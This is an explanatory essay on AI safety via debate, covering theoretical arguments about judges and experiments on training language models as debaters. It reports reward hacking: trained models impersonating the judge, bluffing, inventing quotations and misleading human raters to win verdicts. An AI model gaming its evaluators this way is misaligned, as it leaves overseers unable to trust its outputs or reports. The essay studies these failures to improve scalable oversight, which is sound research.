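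"AI Safety via Debate" also acknowledges that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. But if both debaters were rewarded for honesty instead, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because the judge has no independent test of honesty. Making them opponents at least gives each a reason to expose the other's lies.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It would help a good judge do better, but debaters would exploit a bad judge's biases and make the results worse. Their intuition is that a threshold of ability might separate the two cases, but they didn't know which side of it people are on. In one of their informal tests, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson who was present throughout picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never realised what had gone wrong.

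Irving worried that an AI model might need to be about as intelligent as a person to predict the judge's verdicts reliably. If so, researchers would have to make the model trustworthy before using it to train trustworthy debaters, and he considered this problem unresolved.

It is also hard to test whether debate works on the questions it is meant for. If researchers had another source of the right answers, they could train AI systems on those answers directly, but without one they can't tell whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The results would be reassuring about harder questions only if people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others, which Irving and Askell thought would need separate experiments.

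## Does a judge's verdict do the same job as a final score?

For training, a judge's verdict does the same job as a final score. A program that learns by self-play needs a signal of who won, and a verdict can provide that as easily as a count of the board can.

A judge's verdict settles who won a debate, as a final score does in Go, but it can be wrong about who was right, which is what the person asking the question wanted to know. Winning in Go means having more points, so the score can be wrong only if someone miscounts, and anyone can count again. The winner of a debate is whoever the judge picks, even if that debater is wrong.

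This leads to the objection that debate is circular:

1. Self-play makes a system better at whatever wins.
2. In a debate, whatever persuades the judge wins.
3. A judge can prefer a false answer to a true one.
4. So self-play makes debaters more truthful only to the extent that verdicts follow the truth.
5. On the questions that people most want debate for, nobody has the right answers to compare the verdicts with.
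6. So a debater's wins on those questions can't show that its answers are true. The evidence has to come from somewhere else.

Irving and colleagues accept most of this and leave the question of whether people judge well enough to experiments. Debate could still work even if the conclusion is true. A judge who happened to be right about every debate would train perfectly honest debaters, but nobody could tell from the verdicts alone that the judge was right.

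*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which repeats the comparison with Go, offers a standard that doesn't require an answer key. The standard is a hypothetical process, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. M would be far too large to run, but a debate succeeds if it gives the same answer as M while following a single path. This gives "correct" a definite meaning, provided M itself reaches the truth. However, as Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), M typically consults people at the ends of its branches, so it still relies on human judgement, whereas the full game tree of Go ends in positions that anyone can count.

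### What the debaters are rewarded for

Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* distinguishes winning from being right. The debaters can see the state of the world, w, but the judge mostly can't. For each question q and answer a, a function τ gives the answer's deviation from the truth, which is 0 for a correct answer and larger for worse ones. If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ might be how dissatisfied the diner would be.

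The debaters choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. At the end, the judge checks the world once, for example by comparing two menus, and divides the reward between the debaters. The outcome, o, is the answer of the debater who receives the larger reward. The debate error, τ(q, o, w), is how far that outcome deviates from the truth.

Once the debaters have given their answers, the argument is like Go, a game in which both sides see every move and one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, meaning an expected reward that each side can guarantee itself by playing well enough, so self-play has a definite target. But the reward depends only on what the debaters said and what the judge's check revealed, not on the function τ.

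A debate is ε-truth-promoting if, in every possible world, no outcome of optimal play has an error greater than ε. If ε is 0, the debate is called truth-promoting. Having a winner doesn't guarantee this property, so someone has to establish it for each kind of question and judge.

Kovařík and Carey give four examples of questions for a debate: the solution to some equations, which restaurant to visit, which of two immigration policies is better for society, and who wins a game of Go. For the equations and the game, it is easy to tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. For the restaurant and the policies, a misleading argument may win.

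The restaurant and policy debates also differ in how much feedback the judge gets. The diner finds out how good the advice was by eating dinner. The judge of the policy debate may never find out whether the verdict was right, because a government can adopt only one of the policies and never sees what the other would have done. Its citizens may also disagree about what counts as better.

### Ten coins

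A debate can go wrong even when the judge is unbiased and careful. Kovařík and Carey show this with a question whose answer is yes only if K facts are all true.

Suppose ten tossed coins lie under ten cups, and all ten show heads. Alice and Bob debate whether they are all heads, with Alice saying yes and Bob saying no. The table also holds many other cups that are irrelevant to the question, and both debaters know what is under every cup. Each may lift five cups, and neither can fake a coin.

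Alice lifts five of the ten cups and reveals five heads. Bob lifts five irrelevant cups. The judge works out that the chance of heads under all five remaining cups is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

and names Bob the winner. To prove her case Alice has to reveal all ten facts, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. If each of them could lift ten cups, Alice would win. In general, this kind of debate is truth-promoting if each debater has enough turns to reveal everything relevant, but with even one turn too few, there are questions on which optimal play gives the worst possible answer.

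The judge's arithmetic is fine if nobody chose which coins to reveal, but Bob knew where every coin was and could have won at once by showing a single tail. A judge who considered this would conclude that there was no tail and rule for Alice. People reason the same way when they treat one game of Go between strong players as evidence about the moves neither side tried. The judge would get the right answer after one turn by following the rule "yes, unless Bob shows a tail", as long as Bob could find a tail if there was one.

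That rule doesn't help with every question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the number of heads is odd. No single coin refutes either answer, and the judge's estimate stays at 50% until somebody lifts the last cup. But the debaters in this model can only reveal facts. If Alice could also claim that there were three heads under the first five cups, Bob could challenge the claim and they could narrow the dispute, as in the prime-counting game. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to making debate work.

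Repeating a debate with the speaking order reversed can also reveal an error in the judge's final belief, even when the right answer is unknown. If the judge ends at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, at least one of these beliefs is off by 0.2 or more. But reaching the same belief in both orders doesn't show that the debate worked. In the coin example, the judge ends at 1/32 whoever goes first, and the truth is 1.

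### Choosing how to judge

Anyone training a program to play Go can take the scoring rule from a rulebook, but training debaters requires deciding how the judge should pick a winner. The coin example shows that two sensible rules can give opposite results.

The coins also make the judge's job easier because nobody can fake them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers debaters who can say anything without penalty and care only about persuading the judge. Whatever rule the judge uses, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater gains by abandoning alone) in which the verdicts are no more accurate than they would be without a debate. Economists call this babbling because the messages contain no information about the truth. This is a worst case, and training might well find a better equilibrium.

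*How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that telling judges to rule for whichever side they honestly think is right could fail even with a sincere judge. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and the question is the sum of a long list. One debater says 92 and offers no support. The other says 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The debaters are supposed to keep splitting the list until they reach a sum that the judge can do. But the judge can't check 50 or 41 either, so the second debater has gained nothing by splitting the list and has given the opponent more to attack. If the judge also believes that whoever answers first is usually honest, the first debater can win by refusing to elaborate.

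Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that the judge should follow a stricter rule. If nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes the debater could have defended it in the time remaining. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they hold a shorter debate on that claim, and the judge rules on that alone. Under this rule, the debater who refuses to explain 92 loses to one who gives reasons that nobody challenges. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption would be false early in training, when debaters still miss obvious lies. He called it an open research question how much a judge can infer from two conflicting answers that both survive a debate of a given length.

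Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, defended honest judging. She had pictured debates over yes-or-no questions in which each debater is assigned a side, so the judge has no reason in advance to expect either to be right. abramdemski agreed that assigning sides greatly reduced the problem. But one debater then always has to argue for a false answer, so debate can no longer reward both for telling the truth.

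For open questions, Kosoy suggested that the judge state the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the first and second debaters' answers are correct. The first debater's reward would be p₁ − p₂ and the second's would be p₂ − p₁, so two debaters who gave the same true answer would tie at 0. abramdemski objected that debaters who give the same answer learn nothing from the result.

Choosing a rule can also be treated as a mathematical problem. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives an efficient way to calculate how often a rule would pick the wrong debater, and limits on how low that error can go in several kinds of game. The calculation takes as given which debater ought to win. It can therefore help people choose a rule for debates they already understand, but they would still have to assume that an unfamiliar debate works the same way.

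### A judge who is right 95% of the time

The theorem that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. How much does it matter if the judge makes a few?

Here is an invented example. An honest debater has a line of attack that ought to win whatever the liar says. The liar has 20 possible replies, each leading to a different end point. At every one of these the judge should rule for the honest side, but has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. Both debaters know the judge well enough to predict the mistakes. The honest line works only if the judge is right about all 20 end points, because otherwise the liar will choose one that the judge gets wrong. The probability of this is

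$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So a judge who is right 95% of the time gives the honest debater about a 36% chance of having a safe line. With three such lines to choose from, the chance that at least one is safe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^3 \approx 0.74$$

With a Go score it would be 1, because every end point gets the right result. The same calculation with other numbers gives:

| Judge's error rate | Liar's possible replies | One honest line | Three honest lines |
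|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0% (a Go score) | Any number | 1 | 1 |

A judge who makes a fifth as many mistakes does about equally well against a liar who can find five times as many replies. This is worrying, because training is supposed to make the debaters better at finding replies and does nothing to improve the judge. (The example leaves out the chance that the honest side could win by exploiting the judge's mistakes too.)

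The results depend heavily on the judge's errors being independent. If he were either right about all 20 replies to a line or wrong about all of them, a single line would be safe 95% of the time. But if he were either right about all the replies to all three lines or wrong about all of them, having three lines would be no better than having one.

Researchers have found a similar problem in game-playing programs, which rely on estimates when they can't search to the end of a game. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews work showing that searching further can lead to worse moves, because the search picks out errors in the estimates. The effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the estimates take only a few distinct values. It is uncommon in real games such as chess, and *Learning to Play* also reports that it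 seldom occurs in practice.

Debaters can make a vast number of possible statements, but the verdict usually has only two values. So whether the reassuring experience with chess carries over to debate may depend on whether a judge who is right about one argument tends to be right about similar ones. It might also help if judges could recognise a decisive point early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) found that searching deeper made play worse when a program could recognise wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but not when it could recognise some of them higher up.

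Irving proposes a way to make debate safer when the judge is wrong on a small fraction of questions, ε, and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes on up to a fraction ε of questions. With unlimited computing power, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that holds up under the worst errors the judge could be making. In the invented example, this would mean having spare lines that don't all fail together.

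In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving gave two suggestions. Researchers could sometimes get more accurate judgements by paying larger teams of experts to spend longer on a question, and compare these with the ordinary judge's. Or they could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, which he admitted was not a great option. The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. A judge who is wrong about 5% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters lead him to.

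### Does a judge know the rules of argument?

Ngo (2021) argued in *Why I'm excited about Debate* that debate was probably the most promising line of safety research. He had originally dismissed it because human debates are not very good at finding the truth. He changed his mind partly because of the idea that one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the rest of the game tree. Human debaters aren't strong enough for a single debate to provide such good evidence, but Ngo thought AI debaters might be. He compared them to people who could consult a large team of experts before making each argument. An honest debater would sometimes lose through a small slip, but repeating the debate many times could reduce the effect of luck.

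Repeating a debate evens out the debaters' slips, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Charlie Steiner replied to Ngo that the case for debate failed at the comparison with Go. People know exactly how Go is played and scored, and they need a computer only because the game tree is too big for them to search. To use debate in the same way on moral questions, they would have to "know the rules" of argument well enough to recognise a good argument and need help only with finding it. If people have weaknesses as judges, the search will look for those too. Researchers could try to correct the weaknesses first, but Steiner thought that the AI's safety would then come entirely from that correction.

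He also pointed out that a Go player can't place a stone that changes the layout of the board so that the opponent can't win. A debater might be able to influence the judge in a comparable way. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which the debater doesn't need to be able to carry out as long as the judge believes them.

Rafael Harth asked whether Steiner's objection applied to physics and mathematics, or to a question such as which design for a safe AI system was provably secure. Steiner replied that defining a safe system was partly a moral question. He said that if people could agree on a written specification, whether a system met it would be a more objective question, but a debater might still win by what people would regard as cheating. He could imagine changing his mind after seeing debates between superhuman litigators.

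### Three replies

One reply is that the debaters narrow their disagreement, so the judge rules only on what is left and not on the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) aims for rules under which the answering debater is right about almost every question in every equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with rules that make honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. If a claim is false, the opponent can efficiently find a flawed part of it to show the human judge.

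This answers the objection when the judge can check the last claim without relying on opinion, as in testing whether 15 is prime. Otherwise it weakens the objection, because people probably make fewer mistakes about small claims. But the verdict still decides who wins, and the debaters still influence which small claim the judge sees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests that theorists can't improve debate protocols much unless they make some assumptions about how the judge reaches decisions.

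The other two replies were to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued under the same post that a strong enough search for sentences people rate highly would find ones that break their judgement. The commenter William_S suggested having people judge one step at a time. If an AI produced single steps of a mathematical proof and the rater couldn't see the earlier ones, he wouldn't expect this kind of cheating. A proof of a harder theorem can use more steps without using harder ones. He thought debate on other subjects might work if researchers could divide arguments the same way, though he wasn't sure they could.

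For proofs, this does answer the objection. The rules of logic determine whether a step is valid and a computer can apply them, so the debate in effect has an external scoring rule. Other arguments are harder to divide. Suppose three witnesses say that a bridge is unsafe, but all of them read it in the same newspaper. A judge who considers each witness separately might find three good reasons to believe it, when there is only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces of evidence simply add up, but the researchers aren't sure that it works in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate still has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

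Ngo largely agreed with Yudkowsky that judges would eventually fail. He hoped that debate would first let people reliably judge more complicated arguments than they can now, and that this would be enough to help them find better ways of making AI safe. He had no strong feeling about whether this hope was justified. If it is, debate doesn't need a judge as reliable as a Go score, but its users need to know roughly where the judge stops being reliable, and they can't learn that from the verdicts.

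His post also suggests letting debaters make predictions that people can test, which might supply part of the missing check. Debate experiments at the time didn't allow this, although science has relied on such predictions for centuries. If Alice says that a metal will melt at 400 degrees and Bob says that it won't, somebody can heat it, and the result won't depend on who was more persuasive. But this helps only when a claim has consequences that people can observe in time, and many of the moral claims that worried Steiner have none.

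## What do AI systems learn when they are trained to win the verdict?

Yudkowsky's argument under Ngo's post was about a simpler setup than debate, in which nobody argues back. An AI system writes a sentence, a person rates it from 1 to 100, and training makes highly rated sentences more likely. He expected this to go wrong even if the system aimed only at a high rating for its next sentence.

He called the rating U, the sentence's real value V and the rater's error D, so that U = V + D. Anyone who picks the sentence with the highest rating is selecting for real value and for error at the same time. Suppose V and D are independent and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 0, with a variance of 1 for V and σ² for D. A sentence with a rating of u then has an expected real value of

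$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

If the errors vary as much as the real values do, σ² is 1 and a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If σ² is 10, a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of only 1, and the other ten points are error.

Even that sentence is better than average, and in this model a higher rating always means a higher expected value. The real trouble starts when the rater is much worse at judging some sentences than others. Here is an invented example. For 99% of possible sentences the error has a variance of 1, and for the other 1% it has a variance of 10:

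| Rating | Share of sentences with this rating that come from the badly judged 1% | Expected real value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 87% | 0.86 |

Searching for higher-rated sentences finds better ones up to a rating of about 4. Above that, it mostly finds sentences that the rater overrates, so the ratings keep rising while the quality falls.

Yudkowsky's example was an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet". The count was a good guide while writers weren't thinking about it, but it stopped working once spammers started filling their pages with the word. Similarly, a judge's good record on ordinary arguments is weak evidence that the judge will be right about arguments that a powerful search has picked to sway them. Yudkowsky thought human judgement had evolved to withstand only about as much persuasion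 as other humans could produce.

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out the errors. The question is whether that is enough to keep the search honest.

### One task, three sources of reward

The most direct test so far came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the same model on the same task with a judge's verdict and with a mechanical check. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI model decides the rewards used to train another. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted.)

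The task was competition mathematics, with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers had an answer key, and they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on half the problems and kept the other half for testing. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze. On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

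In the simplest condition, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate condition, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. In the last condition, a program replaced the judge and compared Alice's answer with the answer key. This verifiable reward is the closest thing in the experiment to a Go score.

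The judge ruled eight times on each solution. If it sided with Alice six times, she got 0.75, and Bob, if he was playing, got 0.25. Both could reason privately at length, but the judge saw only what they chose to show it. When there was a judge, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

| What decided Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on the test problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
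| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, or about 45% of the gap. The gain is small in absolute terms, and the answer-key figure comes from a single training run, compared with three for the judge alone and four with a critic. The researchers calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak is higher than the peak with the judge alone, but they warn that this overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

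They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, much as in the invented example. Someone without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, but stopping late did much less harm.

### How far the judge could be trusted

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

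$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts *a* of the right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* of the wrong answers and rejects *d*. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose rulings are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 69 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The share of correct rulings drops only from 85% to 74%, because most of Alice's answers are right. But the coefficient drops from 0.63 to 0.29, and Alice's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

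In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice faced the judge alone, but it stayed stable for much longer when Bob was also in the game.

Kenton and colleagues also checked that the debaters were improving and not just cycling through the same strategies. A self-play win rate can't show this, because it may stay flat while both sides get better. So they matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice at about 40%, when her accuracy also levelled off.

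### What Alice and Bob learned to write

When Alice had only the judge to convince, she learned to impersonate it. She added comments to her solutions that looked as if the judge, or a critic who wasn't there, had written them. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated her steps instead of checking them.

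The impersonation didn't depend on the problem, so Alice could use it everywhere. Kenton and colleagues think this explains a difference in how well the training carried over to new problems. When the reward came from an answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on the test problems. With a judge, this gap was much smaller, and the contrast between the two methods was even clearer when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. A judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematics has to be learned more piece by piece. If so, a few problems on which a trick works could teach a model to use it on every problem.

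When Bob was there to object, Alice didn't develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that she really had skipped. He also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers could be complex. Quibbling sometimes won him a few of the judge's votes, but seldom most of them.

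Bob's default instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm that a solution was correct if he found nothing wrong with it. But he received a reward only when the judge ruled against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He ended up behaving like a version of Bob instructed to make the strongest case against her.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, argue that this is mostly acceptable. After training, users would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Bob's role is to ensure that her answers can survive a determined attack, and the method can work correctly even if he lies. This goal is more modest than the hope behind the 2018 proposal, which was that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters.

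They were less happy with how Bob did it. He wrote in bold and in capitals, and insisted that the judge had to rule against Alice because her solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

### Why Bob had a word limit

Preliminary experiments did not limit the length of Bob's critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and because the judge was biased towards long texts, Bob soon won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded the limit. The limit did not apply to his private reasoning.

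All three limits worked about equally well, although with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that, at least with current models, debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

The word limit helped balance the game, as White's extra points do in Go. Those points don't affect whether the board is counted correctly, whereas the word limit also had to protect the judge. But if Alice has made a subtle mistake, 150 words may not be enough to explain it to a judge who couldn't have found it alone.

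Bob also has the advantage of speaking last. He can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will stand up to whatever he thinks of. Letting her reply made no difference with the standard judge.

Letting Alice reply to Bob did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge had little chance of solving the problems itself. It stayed reliable longest when Alice could reply, less long when Bob gave a critique but she could not reply, and least long with Alice alone. When she could reply, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been without a reply under the standard judge.

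Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and Alice replied in capital letters. Despite the poor quality of the debates, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it saw Alice's reply, and her first answers improved.

### Telling the judge the truth

The 2018 proposal depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by freezing Alice and training only Bob, this time with the answer key. In one version, Bob earned a reward for saying correctly whether Alice's answer was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he learned slowly when he earned the reward only for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, by attacking a wrong answer or defending a right one.

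So Bob could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from its reactions, or too reluctant to change its mind, but they haven't yet investigated. Whatever the reason, a debater needs more than the right answer to win, and a judge that resists false arguments may also resist true ones.

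The researchers got better results with debaters told to mislead. They instructed Alice to give wrong final answers, and at first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction (for example, by remarking that she was supposed to give a wrong answer). As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. This happened with and without Bob, although with Bob the judge again stayed reliable for longer. But ignoring an instruction is probably much easier than unlearning a habit of deception from earlier training, and the researchers left that harder problem for later work.

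When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, training didn't stop him from inventing errors, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it had with an ordinary Bob.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write numbered steps of limited length, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. This second result is only weak evidence against William_S's idea of having people check single steps, because the judge still saw the whole solution and ruled on the final answer.

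### A critic that rejects everything

Wells and colleagues used a similar design in 2026, in a project that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, and their judge got worse. They trained a Qwen model as both proposer and critic on an easier set of mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. Accuracy rose further with a critic than with the judge alone, though not as far as with an answer key. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer of two formats, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

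The judge was now rejecting right answers, whereas Alice's impersonations had led it to accept wrong ones. Each debater had pushed the judge toward the verdict it was rewarded for getting.

Answers may have improved while the verdicts got worse because training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above their average. Suppose the judge gives a right answer 0.8 and a wrong one 0.4, and the critic's attacks reduce these scores to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects right answers most of the time, but training still favours them because they score higher than wrong ones. The same thing may have happened when Kenton and colleagues told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Training a proposer may therefore need only a judge that scores better answers above worse ones, even if its verdicts are often wrong, whereas a Go score has to be right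 about who won. This would no longer hold if the critic's attacks worked so much better on right answers that wrong ones scored higher.

It isn't clear why the two projects differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The plots from Wells and colleagues also came from single runs, so chance may have played a part.

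### Does the critic need training?

The 2018 proposal relied on self-play to make both debaters stronger. Most later experiments with language models have tested debates without training any models, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explicitly do not address the value of training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, took an intermediate approach. They had a model write many answers and kept the ones the judge liked, without changing the model's parameters.

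For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates. To imitate a certain amount of training, they worked out what would happen if the proposer drew n of its solutions at random (possibly the same one more than once) and used the one with the highest score. A solution that ranks r-th from the bottom among N has a probability of

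$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

of being chosen. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance if n is 1 and an 18% chance if n is 10. The same method can make the critic stronger, by choosing the critiques that most reduce the proposer's score. The researchers could therefore strengthen one side and leave the other alone.

The experiments covered programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge preferred made the proposer more likely to win but less likely to be right. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy on the programming problems and also helped with the proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic further improved results on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened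 them on the proofs.

But nearly all the benefit came from having a critic at all, and it made almost no difference whether the critic's arguments were its strongest or an ordinary sample. If that held in general, it would undermine the analogy with self-play in Go, where a stronger opponent is supposed to make the other player stronger. In preliminary experiments, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice.

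The two results may be compatible. Over a long training run, Alice can learn what a frozen critic always misses, much as the adversary programs learned what a frozen KataGo always missed. Picking the best of a few dozen answers to one question doesn't let her learn this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't discover tricks that work on every question, and impersonating the judge was such a trick. Its main experiments covered only 28 questions. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The group regards the value of a stronger critic as an open question.

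### Two experiments from 2024

Before 2024, the only published attempt to train language models as debaters for this purpose had not made judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got a small improvement in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters argued over multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so one of them was always arguing for a wrong answer.

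Researchers trained a fairly small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo in debates. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. The researchers also trained models for consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. The consultants also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

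After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, whose assessments of which versions of the debater were stronger largely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

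Rebuttals don't seem to have been the reason. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge also did just as well after one-round debates, which left no chance for rebuttal, as after two-round debates. Most of the benefit came from hearing evidence for both sides. That is useful, but the 2018 proposal relied on the debaters refuting each other.

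The other experiment involved human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Nobody argues against it. They recruited people to check the answers to questions about stories and to programming problems, with three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. Training made people approve more of the answers but hardly made the answers more accurate:

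| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitation of people judging similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, imitation of general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last row shows that mechanical checks can fail too. A computer ran the two tests, so nobody's opinion affected the reward, but a program could pass both and still be wrong. The trained model's faulty programs also often passed the tests that people wrote on their own, and they were harder to read.

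The danger may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story questions were nearly impossible to answer. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the story, and the model in training saw only the beginning, which in most cases wasn't enough to answer the question. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and was likely to learn to sound convincing instead. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, accuracy rose from about 49% to about 72%, and the judge exploitation disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment.

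Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the story was meant to simulate raters who don't have time to read long documents. Their numbers are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training does, but they show what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Both may be true of some questions that debate is meant for.

### Without an answer key

A model can become more accurate at competition mathematics by learning to win verdicts from a weaker judge, and a well-restrained critic can stop it from learning to fool the judge instead. The mechanical check still did better, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate levelled off before matching it.

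Debate may help less when nobody can check the answers. The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided, so it could often get some way towards the answer before Bob said anything. Mathematics problems also have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues think a judge would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one if Alice and Bob were arguing about whether a policy was fair.

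However, the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. If Bob exposed a mistake in the reasoning, the answer might still have been right, so the judge would have had to solve the problem to find out. On a task where the reasoning itself matters, the judge would only need to recognise the mistake, which debate is supposed to help judges do.

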